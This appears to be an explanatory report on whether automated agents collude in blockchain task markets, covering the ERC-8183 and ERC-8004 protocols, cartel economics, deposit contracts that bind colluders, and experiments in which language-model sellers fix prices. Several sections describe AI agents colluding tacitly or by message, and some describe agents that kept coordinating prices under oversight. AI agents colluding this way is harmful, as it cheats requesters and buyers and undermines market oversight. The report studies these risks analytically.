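# Collusion among automated agents in decentralised task markets, and whether stake and reputation deter it

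## What is a decentralised task market, and what can colluding agents do in it?

A decentralised task market lists jobs, judges the work and pays for it under shared rules that no operator can overrule. The rules are programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep in identical copies and add to by a common procedure, so no single party can rewrite an entry or stop a payment. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules.

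The traders in these markets are agents, programs that take economic actions for an owner who does not approve each step. Today they are usually built on a large language model. An agent might hire another agent to translate a document, label images or check a piece of code, and the hired agent may subcontract the work. Someone then has to judge the work, and the judges are often agents too, with their own owners and interests. If a judge and a worker coordinate to approve bad work, the contract still pays out as programmed, and the buyer has nobody to complain to.

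### One job, from posting to payment

Suppose an agent needs 500 customer complaints sorted by cause and offers $100 for the job. It is the requester, the party that posts a task and pays for it. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, set out what happens next in enough detail to program it. (They call the requester the client and the worker the provider.)

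The requester creates the job by sending the smart contract a description, a deadline and the address of an evaluator, the agent that will decide whether the work is acceptable. An address is an account on the blockchain, and anyone can open as many as they like. The requester can name a worker immediately or collect bids first. Once the requester and worker agree on a price, the requester pays $100 into escrow, where the contract locks the money until somebody accepts or refuses the work or the deadline passes. The requester cannot withdraw it alone, which protects a worker who has already started.

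The worker sorts the complaints and submits the result, usually as a reference to a file stored elsewhere. From then until the deadline, only the evaluator can act. If it accepts the result, the contract pays the worker, minus any fees. If it rejects the result, the contract returns the $100 to the requester. If it does nothing by the deadline, anyone may then trigger the refund. Crapis and colleagues provide no appeal against any of these outcomes.

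Each job has a single evaluator address, which may belong to the requester or to another smart contract. Such a contract can poll a panel of five agents and accept the work when three of them approve.

The cycle ends with a rating. Crapis and colleagues recommend that the market record each outcome in a separate reputation registry, where a completed job counts in the worker's favour and a refused one may count against it. Software can use these records to compute a reputation score, which influences how much future work an agent gets. For instance, a requester can attach a rule to a job that blocks any worker below a chosen score. An evaluator's verdict therefore determines who receives the $100 and also affects who gets later jobs.

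ERC-8183 requires no deposit from workers or evaluators. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can accept or refuse work arbitrarily, and for high-value jobs they suggest relying on reputation or stake. Stake is money that a participant deposits and can lose for misconduct, and confiscating some or all of it is called slashing. Builders have begun to add both reputation and stake. One contributor to the *ERC-8004* thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum describes a system called AgentChain, in which the requester escrows payment, the worker locks collateral and returns a result, and any observer can dispute the result during a challenge window. The two sides narrow their disagreement round by round to a single step of the computation (11 rounds for four billion steps, by the contributor's figures), the contract checks that step, and the loser forfeits its deposit. This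 works when a correct answer follows mechanically from the input. Most markets still need somebody's judgement, because sorting complaints by cause has no such answer, and neither does most of the work that people would want to give a language model.

For judged work, a contributor to the forum's *ERC-8183* thread proposes a pool of evaluators who each post a slashable stake and serve a warm-up period before they can vote. The system would assign them to jobs pseudo-randomly, in proportion to stake, so that a requester cannot pick a friendly one. The contributor says the design depends on evaluators losing more from slashing than they gain from corruption.

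### The powers of an ordinary platform

The company that runs a conventional freelancing site has several ways to deal with cheats. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, describe operators that suspend or exclude participants, keep transaction histories, and ask for verified payment methods or business credentials. Operators can also rely on contracts and courts. These measures don't identify people perfectly, but they make an identity damaging to lose and tedious to replace.

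A permissionless blockchain does not check identities, so one person can open fifty addresses and present them as fifty independent agents. These accounts are called Sybil identities. Bans are also weak, because an agent with a ruined record can drop its identity and return under a new one. Gatta and colleagues build their whole model around this practice, known as whitewashing.

Requesters can get refunds only under the conditions set by the contract. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, observes that card payments can be reversed because a card network sits between buyer and seller. In an ERC-8183 job, the requester gets the money back only if the evaluator rejects the work or the deadline passes. A requester who discovers a week later that half of the complaints are in the wrong pile has no recourse under the standard.

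A platform can also detect fraud by comparing login times, devices and bank details that its users never see, and it can keep its methods secret. On a blockchain, transactions are public, but most of that private information is absent. Outside investigators can use the public records, as Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* when they flagged most of the accounts that rate agents on three blockchains as coordinated Sybils. But in the registry they studied, only the account that left a rating can revoke it, so investigators cannot remove the false ratings they find. Even a revoked rating stays visible, marked as revoked.

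In practice, whether a market has an operator is a matter of degree. The sample contract that Crapis and colleagues publish with ERC-8183 includes an administrator who can set fees, approve add-on programs and replace the contract's code. A market that deploys it unchanged has a kind of operator with broad power over the rules, though the contract gives the administrator no function for reviewing individual verdicts or checking who owns an account.

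### The protocols in use

Three protocols supply most of the parts of a decentralised task market. The payment protocol came first, followed by identity and then escrow. Gatta and colleagues interpret this as bottom-up standardisation, with the Ethereum proposals codifying practices that developers had already begun to adopt.

x402 is the payment protocol. Coinbase, the American crypto exchange, drives its development, and it launched in May 2025. An agent requests a paid resource over the web, the seller's server answers with a price, and the agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a token designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. An intermediary called a facilitator then carries out the transfer on the blockchain. The whole exchange fits inside an ordinary web request, which suits a data query at a few cents. Nobody judges the result before the money moves. Coinbase reports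 over 100 million x402 transactions and an annualised volume near $600 million, according to Blockport's *OKX launches Agent Payments Protocol for AI payments*. Those are the company's own figures, and a count of payments does not reveal how many were purchases between independent parties.

ERC-8004 deals with identity and trust. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in August 2025, and contributors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase have shaped it. It consists of three registries, each a smart contract that exists once per blockchain.

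The Identity Registry gives every agent a numbered token that points to a file describing its services. The owner can sell this token like any other collectible token on Ethereum, and Singh notes that the agent's accumulated reputation goes to the buyer.

The Reputation Registry stores ratings of agents. Any address can leave a positive or negative number, with optional labels and an optional link to evidence such as a payment receipt. The rater does not have to prove that it ever hired the agent. The registry blocks ratings from an agent's registered owner and operators, but it checks only their addresses, so an owner can still rate the agent from a new account. The registry publishes no official score, so anyone who wants one has to decide which raters to count, and two services reading the same entries can rank the same agent quite differently.

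The Validation Registry lets an agent ask a named validator to check a piece of work independently. The validator records a result between 0 and 100, perhaps after rerunning the task with its own stake at risk. De Rossi and colleagues leave the rules on slashing to whoever runs the validation service. In a later version on Ethereum's standards site, they concede that Sybil accounts can still inflate the reputation of fake agents, and they expect other services to emerge that vet the raters.

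The Identity and Reputation registries have run on Ethereum's main network, where transactions involve real money, since 29 January 2026, and by September Singh counted them on more than twenty networks. The Validation Registry is not yet running alongside them. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it only on test networks, and in September Singh reported that it had gone back for rework. This seems to be the most important gap in the standard, since validation was meant to cover the high-value jobs for which ratings are too weak. ERC-8004 is still a draft.

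The economy of agents hiring other agents still appears to be small, and the number of registered agents is probably a poor guide to its size. Xiong and colleagues counted over 170,000 registered agents on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base by 13 May 2026, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the chain, had a valid registration file with at least one service endpoint, the web address where a customer would reach the agent. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that ratings come overwhelmingly from ordinary wallets and that registered agents rarely interact with each other.

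ERC-8183, the escrow standard behind the job described above, dates from 25 February 2026 and is also a draft. Davide Crapis, who co-wrote both Ethereum proposals, and his colleagues intend ERC-8183 to hold the money and ERC-8004 to hold the records. Some developers have already published escrow contracts. AgentLux, a marketplace for agent services, has one that follows the same pattern and supports x402 payments, and Docs.rs' *erc8183 0.5.0* lists a third-party contract on the Monad blockchain's main network. Independent evaluation is less developed than escrow. One team in the *ERC-8183* thread was running its evaluator service on a test network and required no staking while it prepared for an external audit.

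OKX, a crypto exchange that reports more than 150 million users, may be the largest company to enter this business so far. It opened OKX AI in beta on 30 June 2026. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) quotes an OKX representative calling it "Upwork for Agents", after the freelancing site. On one side of the marketplace, builders list agents with their services and prices. On the other, people and agents post jobs and agents bid for them, according to Sandmark's *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers*. The announcement says that standardised services are paid for instantly per call, while payment for complex work is held in escrow. Each agent has a single lasting identity that builds reputation from both kinds of work.

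How OKX settles a dispute over bad work is less clear. Blockport reported that escrow and dispute resolution were still under development when OKX introduced the payment protocol for its agents, but the June announcement presents escrow as part of the product. OKX AI is also a mixed case under the definition used here. A company runs it, and The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* reports that it opened to developers after a closed beta with 50 service providers. OKX controlled entry to the beta, so it can presumably still control entry. But the lasting identity belongs to the agent, and unless OKX also ties agents to their owners, one owner could run several that appear unrelated.

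### Three kinds of collusion

Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents involved at the expense of the people the market should serve. Agents also coordinate for good reasons, as when a worker hires two subcontractors or evaluators agree on a common marking scheme. Agreement among evaluators doesn't prove collusion either. Five evaluators may accept the same report because it is good, or because they all run on the same language model and overlook the same error. The overlooked error harms the requester, but it isn't collusion because the evaluators didn't coordinate.

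Collusion in a task market can come about in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

One owner may control many accounts. The requester, the worker and two of the evaluators on a job can all be programs on one person's server. The owner needs no agreement with anyone, and there is no partner who could defect or inform, because all the proceeds go to the owner. This is rare in human markets, where identity checks mostly contain it, but it may well be the usual form of collusion in a market where accounts cost almost nothing.

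Several owners may also agree to collude. They have to find one another, divide the gains and trust that no member will take its share and then report the others. A defender can target any of these steps, for example by rewarding informers, which would be useless against a single owner.

Collusion can also be tacit, sustained by expected retaliation without any agreement or messages. Suppose two evaluators with different owners also sell work. Each has learned from past rounds that when it refuses the other's work, the other soon refuses its work in return, so both approve everything. An investigator who read all their messages would find no evidence of collusion.

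In this report, a cartel is a group of agents that colludes repeatedly, whether it has one owner or several. The three kinds can look the same from blockchain data alone, because each can appear as a cluster of addresses that keep approving one another. The early text of ERC-8004 let an agent act as requester, worker and validator without restriction, and overlapping roles like these allow agents to exchange favours.

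### Three harms, in one worked example

The damage is easiest to see in an example with fixed numbers. A task pays $100. Honest work costs the worker $60, mostly for computing and paid data, while junk that superficially resembles it costs $5. The contract draws five evaluators at random from a pool of 100 and pays the worker if at least three accept. Each worker and evaluator has staked $200. Ignoring slashing and evaluators' fees, the worker's profit on one job is as follows.

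| | Panel accepts | Panel refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | $40 gain | $60 loss |
| Junk | $95 gain | $5 loss |

With a careful panel, the worker does better by being honest, since good work earns $40 and junk loses $5. More generally, if the panel accepts honest work with probability *q* and junk with probability *p*, honest work earns 100*q* − 60 dollars on average and junk earns 100*p* − 5. Honest work earns more only when *q* − *p* is greater than 0.55, which means the panel must accept it more than 55 percentage points more often than junk. A cartel can narrow that gap by getting junk accepted or honest work rejected.

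A cartel can raise *p* by approving poor work. When a cartel worker submits junk and three evaluators from the same cartel happen to be on the panel, the requester pays $100 for something that cost $5 to make. The cartel is $55 better off than if its worker had done the job properly, and it can divide that sum between the worker and evaluators however it likes. Members who take turns as worker and evaluator need not pay each other, because they can repay past approvals by approving each other's work.

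The cartel can lower *q* by rejecting good work from rivals. An honest worker whose result the panel rejects loses $60, twelve times what a rejected cheat loses, and its stake may also be at risk, depending on the market's rules. A few such losses may drive it away. Cartel members can also exclude competitors by leaving them bad ratings or by posting jobs on terms that only other members meet. In a bare ERC-8183 job, the requester may be its own evaluator, in which case it can receive the work, reject it, and collect the refund.

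The remaining harm is inflated reputation, which needs no outside victim at the time. A cartel posts a $100 task, its own worker completes it, and the cartel keeps the $100, less fees, and gains a record of a satisfied customer. Selecting evaluators at random does little to prevent this, because the cartel writes the task and can make it so easy that honest evaluators approve the result. Inflating reputation is even easier without a random panel. The sample contract for ERC-8183 doesn't check that the requester, worker and evaluator are different addresses, and it lets a job priced at zero run to completion, so a single owner could create finished jobs for little more than the network's transaction fees.

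These harms reinforce one another. A high score brings the cartel's workers more jobs from outsiders, and each job is a chance to sell junk for $100. If the market also picks evaluators by reputation, as Crapis and colleagues suggest it might, the same score puts more cartel members on panels. Rivals who have lost money to unjust refusals leave, so the remaining evaluators are more likely to belong to the cartel. The market's deterrents are the $200 stakes and the prospect of a worse score, and both depend on someone outside the cartel being able to detect a dishonest verdict and show that it was dishonest.

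## What holds a cartel of agents together?

Colluding agents with different owners can cheat each other as well as their customers. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that any member who can secretly break a price agreement will earn more by breaking it, so every cartel needs a way to enforce its agreement. Members of an illegal cartel cannot sue each other, but they can threaten to stop cooperating. On a blockchain, they can also lock up money that a program will confiscate from any member who cheats.

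### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Suppose two worker agents are the only bidders in a market where requesters post two complaint-sorting jobs per round. Each job costs $60 to do, bids move in steps of $5, the lowest bid wins both jobs, and equal bids split them. The agents agree to bid $110, so each gets one job and earns $50. If one of them bids $105 instead, it wins both jobs and earns $90, while the other gets nothing. If they stop cooperating, bids fall to $70 and each earns $10. Neither gains by bidding lower, because winning both jobs at $65 also earns $10.

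In a market that lasts one round, the agreement fails because an agent makes $90 by undercutting and only $50 by keeping to the agreement. In a repeated market, an agent that undercuts in one round may lose its partner's cooperation in later rounds. The simplest retaliation is permanent. Both agents bid $110 until one of them undercuts, and both bid $70 in every round after that.

Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the value today of a dollar that the agent expects in the next round. It falls if the agent's owner is impatient or if there may be no next round. Call the one-round profits *D* for deviating, *C* for colluding and *N* for competing normally. An agent that keeps the agreement expects

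*C* + δ*C* + δ²*C* + … = *C* / (1 − δ),

and an agent that cheats expects

*D* + δ*N* / (1 − δ).

Collusion lasts if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*).

In the example this is (90 − 50) / (90 − 10), or 0.5. At that value, keeping the agreement and breaking it are both worth $100. At 0.9, keeping it is worth $500 and breaking it only $180. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) derive the same condition for two sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Both sellers have to meet it, so one impatient seller is enough to break the cartel.

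Ordinary impatience hardly matters when rounds are short, because at 10% annual interest a dollar received in an hour is worth 0.99999 of a dollar now. The chance of not meeting again matters much more. Consider two evaluators who trade approvals in the pool of 100 described earlier, where the market draws five at random for each job. Each has a 5% chance of judging the other's next job. If there is also a 5% chance after each job that one of them has left the market, they have about an even chance of meeting again. With profits like those above, their agreement would be close to failing.

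If the condition holds, the threat of retaliation would deter a calculating agent, but real agents may not retaliate. Tran and Yu (2026) found in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that prompted language models rarely do.

### What the members can see

So far the loyal member has always noticed the cheating. Stigler thought secrecy was the main difficulty for real cartels, and Keppo and colleagues show how much it matters. If the other member detects a deviation with probability ρ, the required discount factor becomes

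(*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *C* + ρ(*C* − *N*)).

In the example this simplifies to 1 / (1 + ρ). Certain detection gives 0.5, as before. The figure rises to 0.67 if members detect half of all deviations, and to 0.91 if they detect one in ten.

Repeated cheating is harder to hide. Stigler calculated that if a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about each secret discount, a seller who gives a hundred discounts has a 63% chance of being exposed. He thought the public opening of sealed bids, common in government purchasing, was ideal for catching price-cutters because it reveals every bidder's price. Collusion should therefore work best against buyers who report prices fully and correctly.

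A public ledger comes close to that ideal. When a requester puts $105 into escrow, the other agent can see the price and the winner's address as soon as the network records the transaction. The ledger also removes an obstacle that Stigler identified. Members of ordinary cartels often infer cheating from customers who switch sellers, which is difficult when the customers keep changing. A requester in a task market may use a new address for every job, but the ledger still shows the price.

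Cartel members learn less when the record shows a result but not who caused it. Suppose an evaluation panel publishes its decision but keeps individual votes secret. If the panel rejects a cartel worker's junk work, the worker cannot tell whether its partners broke their promise or honest evaluators outvoted them.

Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) shows how a cartel can survive this kind of doubt. In their model, firms observe the market price but not each other's output, so a low price may mean that someone overproduced or that demand was weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then resume colluding. In equilibrium nobody cheats, and the firms know that weak demand caused the low price. They still carry out the price war, because a cartel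 that excused low prices would give its members a reason to overproduce. Evaluators could do something similar by judging honestly for ten rounds after any unexplained refusal. They would lose money, and requesters would temporarily get better quality.

If the members of a cartel can see everything, there may be no price wars. Green and Porter give the example of firms that take turns winning contracts. Each firm knows that bidding low out of turn would end a profitable arrangement, so none does, and outsiders observe only steady monopoly prices. An investigator who searches a blockchain for agreements that broke down may therefore miss the most stable cartels.

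### More members, new entrants and new accounts

The temptation to undercut grows with the size of the group. If five workers share five jobs at $110 and each could do all five, a member that bids $105 earns $225 instead of $50. If we keep the competitive profit at $10 for simplicity, the required discount factor is 175/215, or 0.81. Software can often take on extra work at short notice, so this calculation probably fits agents better than it fits factories. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, groups of three language-model sellers sustained collusion, but groups of five did not. A larger cartel of evaluators wins panel majorities more often but is harder to hold together.

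Outsiders can also undercut the cartel. If the agreed price is $110, any newcomer who bids $105 can take every job. Entry doesn't always destroy a cartel. *Imperfect Collusion On Surveilled Markets With Free Entry* (von Auer and Pham, 2023) notes that illegal cartels usually compete against some outside firms and adjust as firms come and go. Even so, the prospect of entry makes future cooperation less valuable. If there is a 30% chance each round that a newcomer permanently ends the scheme, the required discount factor in the two-agent example rises from 0.5 to 0.71.

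Cartel members can use new accounts to pose as newcomers. An agent can keep bidding $110 from its known address while undercutting that price from a new one, and its partner sees only what looks like a newcomer. The partner can start a price war whenever a newcomer bids low, but then it also gives up its profits when the newcomer is real. The public ledger is much less useful to the cartel here because it records addresses, not owners.

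Disposable accounts also weaken punishments aimed at one member, such as expulsion or a refusal to approve its work. Suppose a member earns $90 by cheating, drops its identity, and rejoins the cartel under a new one after some rounds outside, where it earns $10 per round. The member gains $40 by cheating and loses $40 for each round outside. If it can return after one round, any discounting makes cheating worthwhile. If it has to wait two rounds, members need a discount factor of at least 0.62 for the punishment to deter cheating. Members therefore have good reason to distrust newcomers, but a cartel that admits nobody shrinks as old members leave.

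One owner with many accounts doesn't need retaliation or monitoring to keep them colluding. In the bidding example, the two accounts together earn $100 when they cooperate and $90 when one undercuts the other, so an owner of both has no reason to undercut, even if it will never use the accounts again. Stigler called outright merger the most comprehensive form of collusion. A Sybil cartel, whose accounts all belong to one owner, is in effect merged from the start and can lose business only to outside competitors.

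### Contracts that bind colluders

Separate owners can get some of the same security from a smart contract. Suppose the two workers each deposit $40 in a contract that returns the money if both bid $110 and confiscates the deposit of a worker who bids less. A worker that undercuts now earns $90 minus $40, the same $50 it would have earned by keeping its promise, so it gains nothing by cheating even if the market closes after this round. With a deposit of $41, cheating would leave it $1 worse off.

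In a single round, the deposit must be at least *D* − *C*. A smaller deposit is enough if the agents expect to do business together again. With a discount factor of 0.3, retaliation alone is too weak to sustain the agreement, but adding a deposit of about $23 is enough. Loyal members get the deposit back, so they pay only transaction fees and the cost of having the funds tied up. The contract also removes much of the advantage of disposable identities, because a member that cheats from its registered address loses its deposit before it disappears.

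*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) analyses a contract in which a client sends the same computation to two cloud providers and pays both if their answers match. Each provider leaves a deposit with the client. If the answers differ, a trusted third party repeats the computation, and the provider that cheated loses its deposit, part of which goes to the honest one as a bonus. With a large enough deposit, each provider does better by being honest, so any informal promise to submit the same false answer is worthless.

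Dong and colleagues then showed how the providers could make that promise credible. The one that proposes the collusion pays the other a bribe, and both lock a second deposit in a secret contract of their own. Whoever fails to submit the agreed false answer forfeits that deposit to the other. The required amount is

*t* > *w* − *c* + 2*d* − *h* − *b*,

where *w* is the client's payment to each provider, *c* the cost of honest computation, *d* the deposit held for the client, *h* the third party's fee and *b* the bribe. (Dong and colleagues write the fee as *ch*.) For instance, take a payment of $100, a cost of $60, a client's deposit of $320, a fee of $250 and a bribe of $30. Each provider then has to lock more than $400 with the other. The proposer earns $70 and its partner $130, whereas honest work would have earned each of them $40.

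Under these conditions, collusion is the only sequential equilibrium, meaning that each provider makes its best choice at every stage given what it believes. A much smaller deposit would deter simple betrayal in this example, but the larger one also protects the partner if the proposer submits some other wrong answer. Under the formula, each extra dollar of deposit that the client demands from a provider raises the colluders' deposit by two dollars, but the colluders get theirs back if the plan succeeds, so demanding larger deposits from providers may not deter collusion.

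Creating and running the collusion contract on Ethereum cost about $0.42 at 2017 prices. Dong and colleagues assumed that the providers had different owners and that the task had a single correct answer. They also proposed a counter-contract that rewards a provider for reporting the scheme. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) anticipate a similar contest among robots and other physical agents, in which colluders demand collateral as proof of loyalty and exclude any agent that refuses.

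A contract can also act for members, so that they cannot break the agreement. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) presented working code for buying votes in CarbonVote, a poll that weighted Ethereum users' votes by the coins they held. Sellers deposited their coins, and the contract voted "yes" with all of them. When the poll closed, it returned the coins with any bribe the buyers had offered. Sellers could not take the bribe and vote the other way, because the contract held the coins that gave them their votes.

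In a task market where the evaluator can be a smart contract, a cartel could name one that approves every submission from a list of members' addresses. Its members would then not have to trust one another. Outside requesters could see what the contract does by reading its code, but many might not check.

There is demand for bought votes in decentralised organisations, or DAOs, whose members govern them by voting on a blockchain. DefiLlama's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* names LobbyFi and Event Horizon among the platforms that now facilitate vote buying.

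### What a collusion contract has to observe

A smart contract can punish a cartel member only if it has proof of what the member did, in a form the member cannot later change. An evaluator's recorded verdict qualifies, as does the result that a provider submits in Dong and colleagues' scheme. Votes that can be revised are harder to buy, so Hacking Distributed suggests paying after the vote closes or raising payments over time to keep sellers from changing their votes.

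Secret ballots make vote buying difficult because a voter can take a bribe and then vote as she pleases. A task market that hid individual verdicts would likewise make it hard for a cartel to check how its members voted, though perhaps not impossible. Hacking Distributed describes the "Dark DAO", a hidden cartel whose members run their accounts inside secure processors. The processor can prove to the cartel that the account is running software that will vote as ordered, and it can keep the number of members secret from everyone, possibly including the organisers. In 2018 this scheme depended on a licence from Intel and on hardware that attackers might break. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) also examines Dark DAOs in a broader study of bribery and voting blocs.

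A contract that monitors a list of addresses cannot detect what a member does from other accounts. This weakens a price-fixing agreement, because a member can undercut the agreed price from an unlisted address. Agreements to approve work are easier to enforce when the market assigns a verdict to a particular evaluator, because that evaluator must deliver it from its own address rather than a fresh account. The contract still cannot detect whether a member has privately told a customer about the scheme.

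### Which cartels these markets favour

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) reviewed the conditions that help or hinder collusion for the European Commission. As *Tacit collusion firm asymmetries and numbers* summarises the results, collusion is more likely when prices are transparent, firms interact frequently, entry is difficult, buyers lack bargaining power, and competitors are few and similar in size. In decentralised task markets, prices are highly transparent and agents can interact frequently. Many requesters are probably too small to bargain with a cartel. But open entry and disposable accounts hinder collusion, and they seem enough to make lasting price agreements among separate owners difficult wherever newcomers can win work.

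Evaluation is a more favourable setting for cartels because places on a panel are limited, verdicts are often public, and a contract can check them. Some proposed safeguards would make collusion between separate owners easier still. For example, the stake and warm-up period proposed for ERC-8183 evaluators would make it harder to flood the pool with new accounts, but would also slow the arrival of honest evaluators. They would also give existing members identities that they could not easily abandon, which would make it easier for a cartel to punish a member that cheats.

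## Do AI agents collude without being told to?

Language-model agents whose only goal is profit often charge well above the competitive price, and researchers have seen this with many models and in several kinds of market. There is much less evidence that the agents punish a seller who undercuts, although in theory the threat of punishment holds a cartel of separate owners together. Researchers therefore disagree about whether these agents collude or simply price badly. Almost all the evidence comes from simulated sellers of goods, and few experiments resemble a market for tasks.

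### Pricing programs before language models

The research began with simpler software. A Q-learning program keeps a table of the profit it expects from each price it could charge, given the previous round's prices. It usually picks the price with the highest expected profit, but sometimes tries another at random. After each round it updates the table using the profit it made. Its programmers tell it nothing about cooperating with competitors.

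Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) had such programs sell similar products to the same simulated customers. As Lee recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the programs settled on prices above the competitive level and learned to punish price cuts. If one seller cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both later returned to the high price.

Some evidence also comes from real markets. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations that had adopted pricing software. Lee reports that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted it but not when only one had. If the software merely helped a station predict demand, a single adopter should have gained as well. Musolff (2022) also found price changes on Amazon that were consistent with tacit collusion. Field data like these can show that margins rose, but seldom what the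 programs would have done if a rival had cut its price.

### How the experiments measure collusion

Many later experiments reuse the market that Calvano and colleagues built. Every seller posts a price in each round, and a formula divides the customers among the sellers. Cheaper sellers get more customers, though not all of them, and some customers buy nothing if every price is high. Because the researchers know the formula, they can calculate two benchmarks. At the competitive price, no seller can gain by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price gives the sellers the highest combined profit.

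In Lee's version there are four sellers, and each unit costs 1.00 to supply. Each seller earns about 0.08 per round at the competitive price of 1.33 and about 0.20 at the monopoly price of 2.05. If one seller drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each. The threat of a permanent return to competitive pricing would deter that particular cut if sellers' discount factors were above about 0.54.

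The usual measure of collusion is a profit index,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 if the sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist. In the earlier bidding example, each worker earned $10 per round by competing and $50 by colluding, so workers who average $30 have an index of 0.5, if the agreed bid of $110 is the most that requesters will pay. The index can mislead when prices are too high, because sellers who drive customers away also make little profit. Careful studies therefore report prices as well.

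A high index does not show why prices are high, so some researchers also test for retaliation. They force one seller to cut its price for a single round and watch how its rival responds. Tran and Yu copy a running market, make the cut in only one copy, and use the same random draws in both. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced to drop to 1.63. If the rival then drops to 1.63 too, it has matched the whole cut, which counts as a response of 1.

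Even a seller that cares only about its current profit would match part of a rival's price cut, between 0.29 and 0.44 of it depending on the prices. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as enforcement only if it is larger than this and the original cut is unprofitable for the seller that made it. Q-learning programs met both conditions in the pricing market. They had a profit index of 0.86, answered a cut with one 1.3 times as large, and left the seller that had cut its price first worse off.

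### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents into a two-seller version of this market for 300 rounds. According to Lee's account, they asked each agent to maximise long-run profit and let it see recent results and its own short notes. The agents couldn't communicate, and the prompt did not mention coordination. Prices still rose quickly above the competitive level, and the agents expressed concern about price wars in their notes. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording affected how high prices went.

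Lin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents, acting as firms, decide how much of two products to supply. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. Each withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply, without exchanging messages. The equivalent in a task market would be one agent taking the translation jobs and another the code checks, which would leave each free to charge more. But competing firms also specialise in what they can make cheaply, so a split like this is evidence of collusion only if the firms specialise more than they would under competition.

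Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers to test how robust the high prices are. They used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with public weights, and set each agent's patience by changing the time horizon in its instructions. Two patient sellers settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% if one of them was impatient and to 7% if one had less access to its rival's past prices. A language-model seller facing a Q-learning program sustained prices only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. With three language-model sellers the figure rose to 36%, but it dropped to 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a larger version of the model with a smaller one hardly changed the result. The pair still reached 21%, with the larger model leading on price and the smaller one following.

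Most of these results agree with the theory in the previous section, but they do not imply that a mixture of models is safe. Lee tested eleven combinations of the cheapest models from four providers, with reasoning at the lowest setting, in 20 runs of 200 rounds per combination. The table shows the results for eight of these combinations over the last 50 rounds. In this market the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

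| Four sellers | Average profit index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
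| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The choice of model clearly matters, but mixing models made no significant difference on average, with an index of 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones. Gemini seemed to raise profits in mixed markets, apparently because it opened at the highest price and soon stopped cutting it. The market with one seller of each model was the most competitive relative to uniform markets of the same models. However, none of the differences for individual mixtures remains statistically significant after Lee corrects for testing seven of them.

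The way an owner sets up an agent may matter as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, as in the complaint-sorting example. Agents that set a price every round and saw their rival's full price history kept prices high against copies of themselves. Prices fell towards cost when agents saw only a summary of past results and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds.

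Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in a market where customers were less sensitive to price. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices most. They ran each variant only five times and the results varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

### Auctions and private messages

Sellers in most of these markets could not talk to each other. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested sellers who could. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post offers, and a trade happens when a buyer's offer meets a seller's. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oversight could reduce collusion, but agents under urgent pressure sometimes kept coordinating their prices. Buyers faced inflated prices,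 yet sellers who colluded more often earned less in total.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar test of 13 models. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds with an optional chat channel. The prompt explained how to send messages but did not suggest a purpose. Agents from every developer used the channel to propose minimum prices, and some agreed to take turns winning. OpenAI's o3 model read the logs and scored each game out of ten for illegal conduct. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

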